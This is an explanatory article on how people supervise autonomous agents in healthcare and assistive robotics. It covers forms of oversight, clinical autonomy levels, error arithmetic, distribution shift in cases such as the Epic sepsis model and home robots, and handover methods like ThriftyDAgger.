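# Human supervision of autonomous agents in healthcare and assistive robotics

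## What human supervision of an autonomous agent involves

An autonomous agent under human supervision chooses and carries out actions by itself, while a person can approve or correct those actions, help the agent, or stop it. In healthcare, the agent may be a robot that feeds or lifts someone, or software that renews prescriptions. The supervisor may be a doctor, a relative, an operator in another building or the patient. Hospitals, developers and regulators use supervision as a safeguard because patients, homes and everyday objects vary more than any set of training examples. How much it protects people depends on how it is set up.

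Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, programmed a robot arm to pick up bites of food for people who cannot feed themselves. The arm can lower its fork in six ways, combining three tilts with two rotations. It usually has little trouble with carrot and cantaloupe. Banana is soft and needs a tilted fork, and in most trials the robot stopped to ask its user how to pick it up, then followed the user's spoken answer.

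In Utah, patients can request prescription renewals through software from the company Doctronic. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with the company, the software verifies the patient's identity, reads the drug and dose from a photograph of the bottle, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and works out whether clinical guidelines support a renewal. A physician then checks the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November 2026.

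The diner with the banana supplies knowledge, and only when the robot asks for it. The Utah physician supplies permission, every time.

### The vocabulary

An agent is a robot or software system that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step instruction. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, similarly define agentic AI as a system that perceives its surroundings, reasons about a goal and acts on it without continuous human prompting. A program that marks a shadow on a scan and leaves the rest to the radiologist is not an agent in this sense. The supervisor is whoever can approve, help, correct or stop the agent. This may be the person the agent serves, such as a diner who tells a feeding robot how to hold its fork.

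In supervisor-assisted autonomy, the agent acts alone in most cases and a supervisor handles or checks the rest. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue for a version of this in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*. In their version, the AI acts alone on some patient cases and supports a clinician on the others, using criteria fixed in advance to decide which cases it handles alone.

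A query is a request for help or information that the agent sends to a supervisor. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor changes, takes over or stops what the agent is doing, whether or not the agent asked, such as rejecting a renewal or pressing a robot's stop button. The agent usually keeps control after a query and uses the answer to continue, whereas in an agent-initiated handover it gives up control. The clinical agents in Utah's pilots must hand over control when they meet a case beyond their limits, such as a worsening condition or a mismatch in the patient's record, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A patient in one of these pilots can also start a transfer by asking for a human at any point, without giving a reason.

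Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested an agent and those it encounters in use. Banerjee and colleagues deliberately included a small shift in their simulations by pretraining the system on twelve foods and then testing it on two others, banana and carrot. Outside the laboratory, shifts occur without anyone choosing them, and often without warning.

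### Four forms of supervision

Forms of human supervision differ in when the supervisor becomes involved, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

Under prior approval, the agent may prepare everything, but no action takes effect until a person authorises it. If the supervisor does nothing, the agent's mistakes do not reach the patient, though the delay can still cause harm. For example, a patient can run out of pills while a renewal waits in a queue. The weakness of prior approval is the quality of the approval itself. Xie and colleagues warn that oversight of systems made of many cooperating agents can become procedural rather than substantive, so that a person still signs but no longer controls much.

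In live monitoring, the agent acts first while a person watches and can stop it. If that person does nothing, the action runs to its end. This suits robots because people can see their movements. But watching helps only if the failure shows in time and stopping still does some good. If a robot is turning a patient in bed and the nurse notices the bad grip only once the patient has begun to slide, the patient may fall even though the stop button works. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) therefore proposes limiting what a machine may physically do by how recoverable its failures are, however competent it has proved. Recoverability depends on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and on whether its consequences stay within bounds. The proposal is conceptual and still needs testing in practice.

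With help on request, the agent acts alone until it meets a case that it rates as too uncertain, and then it sends a query. If the supervisor does nothing before a query, the agent carries on, and the supervisor may not even be looking. If the supervisor does nothing after a query, the agent can wait, give up, or fall back on its best guess, depending on its design. Utah requires its clinical agents to stop. Banerjee and colleagues assumed in their model that the user answers and names the best action, which is a more reasonable assumption for a banana than for a drug interaction. The weak point of help on request is that the agent has to recognise its own difficulty, so it sends no query when it is confident but wrong.

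In retrospective review, a person checks some or all of the agent's actions after they have taken effect. If the reviewer does nothing, the action stands. A reviewer who finds that the agent wrongly renewed a prescription can phone the patient and cancel the rest of the supply, but can't take back the tablets the patient has already taken.

Real systems combine these forms. The Utah renewal software works under prior approval and also hands over cases by itself, and the agreement provides for retrospective review later. In their survey of the literature, Xie and colleagues describe proposals to divide tasks by risk, automating routine ones and holding critical ones for approval. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says that human oversight matters most before a high-consequence or irreversible action, and much less as a nominal final check.

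Utah may write a similar view into law. On 24 November 2026 the state's AI office posted a draft bill for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft counts a review as "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it would not count, which rules out retrospective review and most live monitoring. Prior approval would not count either if the clinician is overloaded, rushed or too poorly informed to judge the case.

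### From advice to delegated action

The form of supervision determines how much authority an agent holds, and several groups have tried to rank that authority on a scale. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, presents a five-level "clinical autonomy gradient".

| Level | Name | What it could look like for a renewal |
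|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software displays the patient's drug history |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software recommends renewing |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Software prepares the order, and a clinician releases it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Software sends the order itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software manages the treatment over months and adapts it as the patient changes |

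The levels apply to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a product, so the same software can be at A3 for renewals and at A1 for dose changes.

The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2 the software begins to produce something executable, an order that needs only a release, and Liu and Liu require a clinician to give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before the release. At A3 this requirement no longer applies. Somebody instead authorises a rule in advance, and the agent applies it to patients whom that person has never seen. The authorisation now covers a class of cases, and a class approved in the spring may by autumn contain patients whom nobody had in mind. Distribution shift therefore matters more at A3 than at A2, where a clinician at least has the chance to notice that a case looks odd.

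The Utah office explains that every prescription renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and that the physician signs either directly or through a protocol set for the AI system. Only a direct signature means that a doctor considered that particular patient, but a pharmacist can't tell the two apart on paper.

Other scales make a similar distinction. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* sorts systems mainly by their authority to execute actions and how independently they operate, so a very capable system still ranks low on authority if a clinician must approve each action. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends describing clinical robots in four separate ways rather than relying on a single label: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who sets the goals, overrides the system and is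 accountable for the result. Separate descriptions are better when the details matter, though a five-step scale is easier to put in a contract. Neither Liu and Liu nor the dentistry framework treats a higher level as an improvement. Liu and Liu add that a system's level is not evidence of its reliability, and that others have yet to test whether independent raters would assign the same levels.

### How errors get through

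The case for supervision rests on simple arithmetic. Let e be the agent's error rate, meaning the share of all cases in which its action would do harm if nobody corrected it. Let f be the share of those errors that go to a supervisor before they take effect, and m the share of the referred errors that the supervisor misses. Harmful errors then reach patients by two routes. Some never go to a supervisor, which is e(1 − f) of all cases, and some go to a supervisor who lets them pass, which is efm. Together:

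harmful errors that get through = e[(1 − f) + fm]

In this illustrative example, an agent errs in 5% of cases and refers 80% of its errors to a supervisor, who misses 30% of those. The rate of harm is 0.05 × (0.20 + 0.24), or 2.2%, so supervision has removed more than half of the harm. In a clinic with different patients, the agent's error rate rises to 15% and it refers only half of its errors. The supervisor is as attentive as before, but the rate of harm rises to 0.15 × (0.50 + 0.15), or 9.75%. The figures per 10,000 cases are as follows:

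| | Familiar patients | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent makes | 500 | 1,500 |
| Errors that never reach the supervisor | 100 | 750 |
| Referred errors that the supervisor misses | 120 | 225 |
| Errors that get through | 220 | 975 |

The agent makes three times as many errors, and more than four times as many go uncorrected. If it had still referred 80% of its errors to the supervisor, 6.6% of cases would have ended in an uncorrected error. The rest of the increase comes from the fall in f, the share of errors the agent refers. A more diligent supervisor could not make up for that fall, because even if the supervisor caught every referred error (m = 0), 7.5% of cases would still end in an uncorrected error.

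Shift can raise e and lower f together because both often depend on the same training. An agent is more likely to choose wrongly for a kind of patient missing from its training data, and whatever it uses to estimate its own uncertainty may not have been trained on such patients either. But f may rise when software can easily detect that an input is unfamiliar, as with a blurred photograph of a pill bottle.

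The formula can also be used to compare forms of supervision. Prior approval of every case sets f to 1 and leaves an uncorrected error rate of em, which is 1.5% in the familiar clinic and 4.5% after the shift. But m may rise, because people who approve a machine's output all day may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without enough checking. Retrospective review of a random 10% sample does little for the patients concerned. Even if every error found could be corrected in time, 4.65% of cases in the familiar clinic would still end in an uncorrected error, compared with 5% without review. The sample is more useful for estimating e and detecting when it has risen.

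The formula leaves out the work of reviewing correct cases. An agent cannot pick out exactly which cases it got wrong, so it refers some correct ones too. Suppose the agent in the clinic example refers 20% of the cases it got right. Per 10,000 cases, the supervisor then receives 400 errors and 1,900 correct cases, so more than four-fifths of the referrals need no correction. Under prior approval, the supervisor reads all 10,000 cases to find the same agent's 500 errors. Setting an agent to refer cases more readily will usually raise both f and the number of unnecessary referrals.

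*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) illustrates a further limit of counting errors case by case. Its example is an invented patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test falls due. The agent moves the appointment, continues the approved dose, truthfully reports that the last result was in range, and closes the task. A reviewer could defend each step, but closing the task may delete the only reminder, leaving nobody responsible for the missing test. A supervisor has no single wrong action to catch, so e is zero at every step even as the danger to the patient grows.

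Liu and Liu propose tracking what they call the recovery margin: whether the patient's body still allows effective correction, whether staff can act in the time left, and whether they have enough reliable information to recognize that correction is needed. When the margin shrinks too far, the agent's permissions should narrow automatically until a person renews them, since a right to override is of little use once correction is impossible. Liu and Liu have not yet set thresholds for the margin or tested the approach on patients.

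### Measuring the load on the supervisor

Workload here means the mental, physical and time demands that supervision places on a person. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People fill it in to rate the demands of a task they have just done. It has six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. The question on temporal demand, in the wording that Banerjee and colleagues used, is "How hurried or rushed was the pace of the task?" Unlike the other subscales, performance is a rating of how well people think they did.

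Researchers often alter the questionnaire. Banerjee and colleagues merged mental and physical demand into one question and used five-point scales. In their online study of queries, participants with mobility limitations rated how "mentally or physically" demanding the task was. Participants without them rated only mental demand, because the team assumed that answering would take them little physical effort. This was sensible, but the two groups' scores do not measure quite the same thing.

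Banerjee and colleagues list the scale's known weaknesses: it is subjective, it gives too much weight to task difficulty, and there are problems with how researchers calculate a total. Their own score illustrates the last problem. It gives 40% of the weight to mental demand, 40% to effort and 20% to time pressure, but leaves out frustration, so someone who finds a robot's questions easy and unhurried but very frustrating would receive a low score. The choice of weights also affects the total. If a person's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.25 for mental demand, 0.25 for effort and 1 for time pressure, the total is 0.4 with those weights and 0.5 with equal weights. Comparing two ways of running the same robot within one study is therefore safer than comparing results between studies, which is why Banerjee and colleagues rely on relative changes.

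Rated workload also differs from time spent. A feeding robot's question may take five seconds to answer but still annoy the user if it interrupts a film for the tenth time. A physician may rate an hour of renewals as undemanding, yet have an hour less for patients. Robotics researchers tend to report ratings and hospitals tend to count minutes, and neither measure can be converted into the other.

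## How clinics and homes come to differ from the training data

In the clinic example, a change of patients tripled the agent's error rate. Only some kinds of change show up in the agent's inputs. Here x stands for everything the agent receives about a case, such as a scan, a set of blood results or a camera picture, and y stands for what it has to get right, such as whether the patient has an infection or how to grip a cup. Training fits the agent to the relationship between x and y in one collection of examples.

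### Inputs, frequencies and relations

Sometimes the inputs change while the right answer for each case stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a model that classified the same 100 slides of thyroid cells twice, once from a scanner's images and once from a smartphone's. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.978 on the scanner images and 0.895 on the smartphone images. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased case than to a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training with artificially altered colours raised the smartphone AUC to 0.960. A robot can face the same problem when someone draws the curtains. A cup still needs the same grip, but the camera image no longer resembles the training images.

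A second possibility is that each condition looks the same as ever but becomes more or less common. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a program that scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At Oregon Health & Science University, with the alert threshold they chose for the comparison, the program flagged 60% of the patients who developed sepsis and 12% of those who did not. If p is the share of patients who develop sepsis, the share of flagged patients who really do is

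0.60p / [0.60p + 0.12(1 − p)]

In Oregon p was 6.4%, and about one flagged patient in four had sepsis. At the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland p was 1.8%, and with the same two rates only about one in twelve flagged patients would have had sepsis. At that rate, an agent that starts treatment on every flag would treat eleven patients wrongly for each one it treats rightly, even though it assesses each patient as well as before. MetroHealth's actual figure was better, at one in five, because the program also raised fewer false alarms there. In a robotic example, the robot in *MolmoB0T* (2026) grasped less reliably at two real doors with handles on the right, probably because few doors in its training data had them there.

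The hardest change to notice is in the relation between x and y, when the same input x calls for a different answer y. Two patients in different cities may have the same infection and the same test results, yet the drug that cures one fails in the other because the local bacteria resist it. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction* lists such differences in resistance and prescribing among the reasons models lose accuracy outside the hospital where they were trained. Similarly, a feeding robot may have learned that an open mouth means the user is ready for a bite. If an illness later weakens the user's jaw, the mouth may hang open between bites, and offering food would then be wrong even though the image looks like thousands the robot has processed before.

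### A sepsis model in hospital after hospital

The program in the Oregon example is the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems. It only alerts staff, so it is not an agent, but an agent that acted on its scores would repeat its errors. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of a clinical model that performed worse in new settings.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations, and the model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own tests at three sites. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research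 suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and Epic disputed the study. Part of the gap arose because Epic had trained the model on one definition of sepsis and the researchers tested it on another. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

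Later studies averaged close to the Michigan figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.83 in the tests cited by *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so in at least one place the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

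The second version, released in 2022, lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for this version across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The first version, run silently on the same patients, reached 0.65 to 0.84. The second version did better, but all four health systems had tuned it, so the study can't show how it performs untuned. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

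Even after tuning, the hospitals needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, on a scale that runs to 100. A protocol under which an agent acted only on scores above 37 would therefore catch a smaller share of cases in Michigan than at Emory. Laboratory routine also mattered, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is back. By the end of that hour, 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients had met the sepsis criteria without a blood count, compared with 10% of Emory's.

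### Newer clinical systems

Some clinical models still predict well years after their training data was collected. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models that predict deaths in Hong Kong's public intensive-care units, each trained on data from a single year between 2008 and 2017. All of them had an AUC above 0.85 on patients from 2018, including the one trained on 2008 data.

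*Auto-MD-bench* (2026) had AI agents build clinical prediction models and then tested the models on patients from outside the original data. The models kept nearly all of their original score on later patients in a cancer registry and on intensive-care patients in new hospitals. On sepsis at a new hospital, they kept only 41% to 63%, and even when the agents had 500 labelled cases from that hospital, the range was 34% to 67%. The original scores did not predict which tasks would see a large drop. The agents compared performance by age or sex within their own data in only six of 168 valid experiments.

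The size of a drop in performance can also depend on the measure. A language model in *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) writes reports on recordings of brain activity. When it trained at one site and wrote reports for another, it scored 0.36 for shared words, against 0.56 for a model trained locally. The score for similarity of meaning fell much less, from 0.87 to 0.80. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from differences in house style, which a supervising neurologist could easily tolerate, although neither score measures whether a report is medically correct.

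Language-model agents face another shift, from being given a complete written case to having to assemble one. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), agents acted as the general practitioner and a second language model played the patient. Diagnostic accuracy fell by up to 21 percentage points as the agents had to do more for themselves. Having to question the patient lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on average, and having to choose tests lowered it by another 7.0. An agent that scores well on complete case descriptions was given information that it may have to gather itself in a clinic.

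### The person holding the probe

Staff often produce the input themselves, so it varies with the person producing it. Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, measured how much this matters for S-Detect, a Samsung program that labels a thyroid nodule "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". Twenty operators at a Copenhagen hospital took turns scanning the same five patients, with ten minutes for each. Eight were final-year medical students, three were first-year registrars, and nine were senior registrars who used ultrasound every week. Each operator scanned the nodule, froze the image that seemed to show it best, and ran S-Detect on that image.

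S-Detect was right in 71.3% of cases on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40% with some operators to 100% with others. Experience did not clearly explain the difference, since the averages were 74.4% for students, 60% for junior registrars and 72.2% for seniors. Every operator used the same program on the same kind of machine, so the variation came from the image and the region the operator had marked in it.

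The sample of patients is tiny, as Li and Wang also stress. Each operator's accuracy is based on five patients, so a score of 40% means two correct. Only one of the five had cancer, and S-Detect recognised that nodule in 15% of scans. A program that called every nodule benign would have scored 80%. The trial is good evidence that operators change the program's output, but it can't reliably show how accurate S-Detect is in general. A retrospective study, *Comparison of an AI-assisted system (S-detect) and sonographers of different experience levels*, gives a far better picture, with an AUC of 0.884 for S-Detect against 0.749 for junior physicians. Edström and colleagues point out that in most earlier studies very experienced operators did the scanning and picked the best image for the program. A clinic that buys S-Detect to support its beginners will be using it on images taken by those beginners.

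### Why no two homes are alike

Kitchens are less standardised than hospital scanners, which come from a handful of manufacturers. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) built simulated kitchens to train a household robot, varying the room layout, cabinet height, door stiffness, handle friction, and the colour and brightness of the light. They also used 80 kinds of mug. All this variation was for a few kitchen chores with rigid objects.

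The user changes too. Someone with a progressive disease may hold their head lower than they did a few months earlier and tire towards evening, and a new wheelchair puts their mouth in a different place. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly tested feeding robots in laboratories, so most of the robots have had little exposure to this variation. The robot arm in Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues' *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* is an exception. Six people with motor impairments ate a meal with it in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room, and one of them, Jonathan Ko, then used it at home for ten meals over five days, according to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). The users managed to feed themselves, but ICT&health's *Robotic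 arm helps paraplegic patient eat independently* reports that at home the robot also had to work beside a bed and in low light, which hampered its standard functions.

Larger counts come from simulation. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Gemma, an openly available language model, as the controller of a household robot in one main house and then in ten other homes. The researchers counted only tasks that a scripted program could complete in the new home, so every task was possible. Gemma completed 42.0% of them, compared with 60.3% of the same tasks in the main house. It could do eleven tasks in the main house but failed nine of them in at least one other home. Gemma also switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where the researchers tested this situation, something it had never done in the main house.

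Baik and Lee made a similar comparison with a physical robot, which put dishes in a sink or a drawer and poured from a bottle into a mug. They tuned π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements, on 200 human demonstrations of each task in a mock kitchen. They trained their own model, SimVLA, only in varied simulations. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot finished the whole task.

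| Where the robot worked | π0.5, tuned in the mock kitchen | SimVLA, trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, as in the demonstrations | 58% of 100 | 38% of 100 |
| Same kitchen, new lighting and backgrounds | 37% of 100 | 35% of 100 |
| Same kitchen, objects and furniture moved | 26% of 100 | 41% of 100 |
| Pantry | 5% of 60 | 43% of 60 |
| Real home | 0% of 20 | 45% of 20 |

Moving the furniture reduced performance more than changing the light did. In the real home, the tuned robot finished no tasks but completed 29% of the intermediate steps, compared with 67.8% in its own kitchen. The robot attempted only two of the five tasks, in a single home, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The comparison between the two robots matters more, because a buyer who tried both in the mock kitchen would have picked the one that failed in the real home.

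π0.5 itself had done well in strange homes before. Its developers, in *π0.5* (2025), trained it on data that included about 400 hours of mobile robots working in roughly 100 homes, then tested it in three real homes it had never encountered. It performed about as well there as in their mock rooms. With demonstrations from 104 places, it also matched a version that had trained in the test homes themselves. The two results are compatible. Broad training carried over to new homes, and the later tuning in a single kitchen, which a new robot or a new task usually requires, narrowed the model again. For anyone who supervises such a robot, the number of different homes in its most recent training is therefore more informative than the total hours.

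A home can also change in the middle of a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) altered simulated scenes after the robot had begun, and every model it tested became less successful. Cosmos-Policy's success rate, for example, fell from 77.4% to 59.3%. New tasks are harder still. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots, a leading model had a success rate of 80.2% on tasks it had been trained on and 25.2% on new ones.

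### Failing without a sign of doubt

None of this would be so dangerous if agents became hesitant whenever they left familiar ground. Many do not, and simple arithmetic explains why. The first Epic model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results into a total z, and converts z into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In logistic regression, a total (z) of 2 gives a probability of 88%. If a patient's values are so far outside the training data that z reaches 6, the formula gives 99.8%. The formula doesn't account for how many similar patients were in the training data, so it can give its most extreme probabilities where there is the least evidence. Large neural networks often end in a similar step that divides 100% of the probability among a fixed list of answers. If the only answers are benign and malignant, the network will label a nodule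 as one or the other even if its training set had no nodules of that kind.

A model's probabilities can be wrong even when new patients resemble those it was developed on. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* applied a finished model to 152 later patients, whose characteristics and rate of thirst were close to those of the original group. The model still ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.88, but it overestimated their risk, and its probabilities were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.58 instead of the ideal 1. Overfitting to the original patients can also produce such a slope, so it doesn't prove that anything had changed. Either way, an agent that relied on these probabilities and asked for help only when its confidence was low would ask too rarely, so f, the share of errors it refers, could fall without anyone noticing.

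Software that checks for unfamiliar inputs can't catch a changed relation, because the slack-jawed diner's open mouth is an ordinary image. A second model may not help much either. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested robot models of different designs on the same household problems and found that their failures were highly correlated, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either is right.

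### When a person knows more

A supervisor can improve on the agent by knowing a relevant fact that is missing from x or by drawing a better conclusion from the same x.

Robots in homes often lack facts they need. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, the robots succeeded less than 20% of the time when something covered the object they needed, and never when it was inside a container. The person who put the glasses in the drawer can tell the robot where they are. The feeding robot's user knows that the jaw has been weak since Tuesday, and a hospital pharmacist knows which antibiotics have stopped working on the ward. These people can correct for a change in the relation between the data and the right decision, which no camera or blood test would reveal. But their knowledge is local, and a doctor in another state, or one newly arrived from a specialist centre where sepsis is three times as common,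 may have assumptions as outdated as those built into the software.

A supervisor's location also limits what they can do. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, studied a nursing robot that collects medicines from shelves. A remote operator has two camera views from the robot and a set of buttons. The operator sees much the same picture as the robot but can interpret it better, for example by working out that a medicine that seems to be missing is behind another item. However, the robot needs someone in the room to clear a cable from the floor or lift a package too large for its gripper.

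A human supervisor adds little when the case is new to them too, or when all their information about it comes from the agent. Suppose a patient forgets to mention a medicine to a prescription renewal program. A physician who reads only the program's record of the conversation will not learn of the medicine. They would have to phone the patient or open another record, and a supervision scheme that allows a minute per case leaves no time for either.

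People who have more information than a program can still fail to tell reliably when to overrule it. In the Copenhagen trial, the operators had examined the whole nodule live, while S-Detect had a single frozen picture, which should have helped them spot its mistakes. They decided whether each patient needed a biopsy, first alone and then again after seeing S-Detect's answer. Judged against a panel of three experts, they were right 69.8% of the time before and 69.3% after. S-Detect's answer led them to change their recommendation in eleven cases, and in seven of those they abandoned a correct one. The trial had only five patients, so it can't settle how often this happens.

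## How an agent decides when to call a person

In live monitoring, a supervisor must keep watching to see when the agent is in trouble. With help on request, the agent must detect the trouble itself, so the supervisor can do other work until called.

### Watching the robot or waiting for its call

In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) have an operator watch the robot constantly and take over by remote control whenever it makes a mistake or is about to. They preferred this to a robot that calls for help because they wanted every task to succeed. Watching also produces useful training data. The next round of training gives more weight to the operator's corrections and less to what the robot did just before each takeover.

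Training runs in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) support letting the person decide when to take over, at least when one attentive person supervises one robot. A simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. When an expert watched every attempt and decided when to take over, all 83 attempts succeeded. When the robot decided when to call the expert, 76 of 86 succeeded, although help was available in every attempt. In a block-stacking task, the figures were 124 of 125 and 111 of 120. When each person supervised three robots, letting the robots decide when to call worked better.

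### ThriftyDAgger step by step

ThriftyDAgger is an early method in which the robot decides when to hand control to a person. The robot first learns by copying demonstrations (30 in the ring task), then practises while a person stands by. At every time step, it runs two tests, one for novelty and one for risk. Newer systems use similar tests.

To test for novelty, the robot uses five neural networks, each trained on a different random resample of the demonstrations. Each network proposes an action, which is a short list of numbers for moving, turning and gripping. The novelty score is the variance of each number across the five proposals, averaged over the list. This score is higher in situations with no demonstrations than in situations with many.

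A familiar situation can still be difficult. One of the researchers' examples is moving a utensil close to a person's mouth, which a feeding robot does at every bite and where a small error matters. A further network therefore estimates Q, the chance that the robot will reach its goal from its present position if it carries on, with a slight discount for successes that take longer. Risk is 1 − Q. This estimate also comes from recorded attempts, so it deserves trust only in familiar situations, and the novelty test has to cover the rest. The robot hands over control if

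novelty > δ or risk > β

Few people could say what the thresholds δ and β should be, so the supervisor sets a budget for handovers, such as 1% of time steps. The program then sets each threshold so that 1% of the situations the robot has visited exceed it. In the ring task, novelty triggered a handover in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. The total was nearly twice the budget because the 1% applies to each test separately.

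Such a budget controls workload, not safety. A very reliable robot will call a person about the strangest 1% of its situations even if all of them are harmless, and a poor robot may fail in many situations outside its strangest 1%. A robot with fixed thresholds may call constantly when it moves to an unfamiliar kitchen. If it instead keeps recalculating the thresholds from recent situations, they rise as its surroundings get stranger, and the calls fall back towards 1% while the error rate stays high. That lowers f, the share of errors the robot refers, just when e has gone up.

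The rule for returning control to the robot is stricter than the rule for handing it to a person. While the person steers, the robot computes the action it would have taken. It takes over again only when that action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for the situations it has visited. Risk has to be in the top 1% to trigger a call, so the lower threshold for ending one keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

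The robot did worse when either test was removed. With a person on call after training, it completed all 20 ring tasks, compared with 18 without the risk test and 12 without the novelty test. Working alone, it completed 73 of 100 tasks, compared with 49 when either test was removed. A physical da Vinci surgical robot that had to lay a cable around four pegs succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help.

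### What each interruption costs

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor in time steps:

burden = C × (L + I)

C is the number of interventions and I is the average number of supervisor actions in each. L is the delay from switching, which covers both taking control and giving it back. Suppose L is 20, because the supervisor has to put down other work and understand what the robot is doing. Ten interventions of 5 actions take 10 × (20 + 5) = 250 steps. Two interventions of 25 actions take 2 × (20 + 25) = 90. The supervisor performs 50 actions either way, so the whole difference comes from switching.

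This is why the return rule matters. It comes from *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a slightly older method from the same laboratory. Its predecessor, SafeDAgger, predicts whether the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's and uses the same prediction to start and end an intervention, so the robot often takes control back too early. LazyDAgger compares the two actions directly during the intervention and requires a closer match before ending it. In three simulated movement tasks, this cut the number of switches by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger. The supervisor in those tasks was another program, so the results provide no evidence about human supervisors.

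In the physical test, a person supervised a robot as it smoothed, aligned and folded a cloth. Over ten trials each, LazyDAgger switched control 21 times and completed 8 trials, while SafeDAgger switched 53 times and completed 2. LazyDAgger needed more supervisor actions, 43 against 34, so whether it saves effort depends on how long a switch takes. In the cloth task, it saves effort if one switch takes more than 0.28 times as long as an action. In one of the simulated tasks, a switch has to take longer than 7.6 actions. These delays are for one switch, while L in the formula above covers two. Both of LazyDAgger's failed trials happened because the robot did not call the person, although its planned action was far from the right one. A better return rule would not prevent such failures.

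ThriftyDAgger's user study shows that the choice of method matters to the person supervising. Ten participants aged 18 to 37 each supervised three simulated robots in the ring task, using four methods in random order. Between calls they played a memory game with matching picture cards. With HG-DAgger, which relies on watching, they had no time for the game because they had to follow all three robots on a screen. The burden column applies the formula to the study's averages with L = 20.

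| Method | Who starts an intervention | Interventions | Supervisor actions | Burden (L = 20) | Rings placed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 179 | 337 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 220 | 420 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 198 | 410 | 5.1 | none |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 234 | 676 | 3.0 | 17.7 |

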